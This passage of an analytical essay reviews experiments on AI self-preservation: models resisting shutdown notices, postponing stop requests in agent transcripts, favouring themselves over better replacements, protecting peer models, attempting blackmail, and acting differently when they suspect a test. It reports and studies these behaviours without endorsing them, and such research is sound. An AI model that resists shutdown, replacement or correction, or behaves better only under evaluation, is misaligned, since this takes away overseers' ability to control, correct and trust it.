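In an experiment first released in 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen models solve a series of math problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

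Instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown, but not equally in every model. When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. When the message added that they should allow it even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent. It fell to 2 percent only when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

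Such a large change within one model is hard to reconcile with a strong goal of survival, unless the model was hiding the goal. The models may also have weighed instructions poorly. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that most models in the experiment resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to outrank the user's instructions. An agent that reasoned carefully about whom to obey should have resisted less, so this looks more like a local response to wording.

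Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that the original instructions were ambiguous because they told the model both to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from doing so, without making clear which mattered more. As Thorstad reports, when the team clarified the priority and explained how to comply, resistance disappeared in the three models it tested. It stayed at zero even when the instructions said that the model would be wiped and replaced. The team also asked for shutdown only after the model had finished its problems, and all three models always complied. Fresh reasoning predicts this result, because the change made staying on no longer useful without making the instructions any stricter.

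Members of both teams agree that the models were mostly trying to finish their task, not to survive for its own sake. This doesn't settle whether the result is reassuring. In an online discussion, one participant objected that a model that obeys a clear instruction may still have recognized that shutdown would interfere with its goal, and may just care more about the instruction. If so, the same reasoning could lead it to other unwanted actions that no instruction mentions. Another participant replied that the result gives no reason to think the model has a general drive to preserve itself. Both points seem right. The experiment supports the premise that models recognize useful means to their goals in at least one context, and shows that an opposing instruction can usually outweigh those means there.

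Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues studied only one task, that the models could do no serious harm in it, and that most of the resistance remaining after the first instruction came from one model, Grok 4.

### One model in several settings

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) covered many more tasks in a newer study, *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a request to stop into records of AI agents at work and observed what a model did next. They used 50 records from each of three collections: software bugs to fix, command-line tasks, and real conversations between developers and AI coding assistants. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten positions in each record, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether a request was genuine. In a smaller set of trials on the same bugs and command-line tasks, they could not.

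The table gives the percentage of responses in which each model postponed the shutdown, refused it or tried to carry on working:

| | Bug fixes | Command line | Developer conversations | Command line, no way to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 |
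| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 23.0 |

Qwen was 13 times as likely to resist on the command line as when fixing bugs, even though it needed to keep running to finish either kind of task. Qwen also resisted about seven times as often in developer conversations as in bug fixes, while DeepSeek resisted about half as often. If each model had a single fixed desire to keep running that some settings brought out more than others, the settings should have affected the models in roughly the same proportions.

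The results therefore fit poorly with a stable goal of continued operation that is strong enough to affect behavior in these tests. They fit better with local habits, or with reasoning that depends on details of the situation. But Biyani and colleagues warn that the three settings used different interfaces and scoring rules, so the task alone does not explain the differences between them.

The models' stated reasons account for part of the variation. On the command line, models called the request suspicious in 39 percent of the resisting responses, most of which came from Qwen. Excluding all the responses that gave this reason would lower the resistance rate across the seven models from 3.6 to about 2.2 percent, still three times the corresponding rate for bug fixes. In other responses, models put finishing the task first or pointed out that it was nearly done. In developer conversations,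 61 percent of the resisting responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about its source can't fully explain the resistance there.

Doubt about whether a request is genuine seems to explain most of Claude Fable 5's behavior. On the command line, it resisted 23 percent of requests it could not verify and essentially none of those it could. When the researchers hid unauthorized stop requests in files the models read, Claude stopped for one of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. An agent that ignores unauthorized requests to stop will appear in some tests to be protecting itself.

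Resistance was lowest in all three settings when the model was told that the people who wanted the work had cancelled it. In developer conversations, the rate was 0.3 percent for cancelled tasks and 2.7 percent for a plain request to stop. Neither request mentioned permanent shutdown, so the main difference may be that a cancelled task no longer gives the model a reason to continue. This comparison isolates the cause less well than the one with the useless shortcut, because an explanation might also make a model more willing to comply.

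These results all concern goals that the models received in their instructions. Biyani and colleagues note that a model might resist more when pursuing a misaligned goal it had acquired in training. They measured only how models respond to a request, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would have appeared fully compliant.

### Swapping the model's role

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for self-preservation in judgments instead of actions. They asked 23 models whether to replace one AI system with another that scored up to five percentage points better on average. Each model judged the same 1,000 cases twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. A model's self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which it recommended the system it was playing both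 times.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5 percent, and a fast version of Grok 4 had the highest, 77.7 percent. Thirteen of the 23 models were above 40 percent. These rates are far higher than those for taking forbidden shortcuts, but here the models only had to give an opinion, without breaking any rule. The bias was strongest when the two systems were less than two points apart, so that a reasonable person could have defended either choice.

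When Migliarini and colleagues asked models to judge as outsiders, the verdicts mostly agreed with those the models gave as the proposed replacement. The distortion came mainly from the role of the system facing replacement, as one would expect if the models were resisting their own replacement. If they had simply argued for whichever side the prompt gave them, their judgment should have been distorted in both roles.

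It is less clear that they resisted for instrumental reasons. In the test cases, the model had no unfinished project that required it to survive. If the bias had come from reasoning that survival was useful, more reasoning should have strengthened it, or at least left it unchanged. Instead, the rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 70 percent with little reasoning to 38 percent with a lot, and the rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 86 to 42 percent when it was allowed to think before answering. The bias looks more like a habit that reasoning partly corrects.

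The bias also depended on how the prompt described the situation. For the version of Qwen3-30B that answers without extended thinking, the rate fell from 77 percent to 68 percent when the prompt called the new system a fine-tuned version of the old one, and to 32 percent when the prompt told the model to accept replacement. The same instruction lowered the thinking version's rate from 33 to 3 percent.

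A low self-preservation rate isn't necessarily a sign of good judgment, since a model that always accepted replacement would have a rate of zero. In a test with real models' names and published results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly every rival, including some with worse results.

Some models also protect other models. Researchers at the University of California who studied this "peer preservation" suggest that it may come from patterns in human data or from a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026). Keeping another model running usually doesn't help a model with its own task, so behavior that looks like self-preservation could partly come from a broader value that has little to do with gaining power.

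### Evidence for a learned disposition

These experiments also bear indirectly on Turner's two predictions about learned power-seeking. Turner expected power to be an easier goal to steer agents toward than most. To check that their judge could detect power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to gain privileges and keep going when told to stop, and the judge found power-seeking in all 40 runs. This shows that a few sentences could steer the model toward power, but not that power was an easier goal than others. A proper test would use equal effort to steer the same model toward power and toward several unrelated goals, then compare how much its behavior changed.

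Turner also predicted that agents would seek power in unfamiliar situations and without any larger plan. The permitted but useless shortcut comes closest to testing this. The models took it in one of 210 cases, which is evidence against a strong disposition of this kind in those ten models, but the experiment could easily have missed a weaker one. *Instrumental Choices* checked for one particular shortcut in each task, so it would have missed an agent that reserved slightly more computing time than it needed. The tasks were also too short to test Turner's mildest examples, which involve small excesses that matter only when they accumulate. Testing for those would require following an agent through many tasks and counting what it still held at the end.

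### When a model suspects a test

A model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested will look safer than it is. Chin (2026) reports in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that, in Anthropic's experiments, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the scenario as real. Migliarini and colleagues found that adding the words "This is an evaluation" lowered the self-preservation rate of the thinking version of Qwen3-30B from 33 to 20 percent, but made almost no difference to the non-thinking version.

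Suspicion of a test can also make a model seem more resistant to shutdown than it is. In the DeepMind team's trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes failed to comply even though its instructions had warned it about the shutdown. In 89 percent of those cases, it raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. A model that resists because it treats resisting as the puzzle may not resist a real shutdown.

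A model's values could seem to change between contexts when the only difference is how often it suspects a test. Suppose a model seeks power in 1 percent of trials when it suspects a test and 10 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of trials in one setting and 40 percent in another, its measured rates will be 1.9 and 6.4 percent, even though both would be 10 percent if it never suspected a test.

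Suspicion of being tested probably doesn't explain the main differences in *ShutdownMod*. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each record was to come from a test. With the shutdown request included, the estimates averaged 0.98 for command-line tasks, 0.95 for bug fixes and 0.79 for developer conversations. If suspicion reduced resistance, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi should have resisted least on the command line, but they resisted most there. However, the models under test may have noticed different things from the two models that made the estimates.

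A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear remarks about being tested in only 11 of their 1,680 trials, and in ten of these the model did not take the shortcut. They acknowledge that they could not detect suspicions the models never expressed. This problem affects comparisons within one setting somewhat less, such as a useful shortcut against a useless one, because a model has about the same grounds for suspicion in both versions.

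The whole field has trouble making its experiments realistic. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), and found none whose results they could confidently extend to real use. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the behavior is. They also point out that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous behavior both realistically and responsibly. For example, no responsible experiment could give a model a real chance at the nearly absolute power that Tarsney thinks would tempt an agent under most goals.
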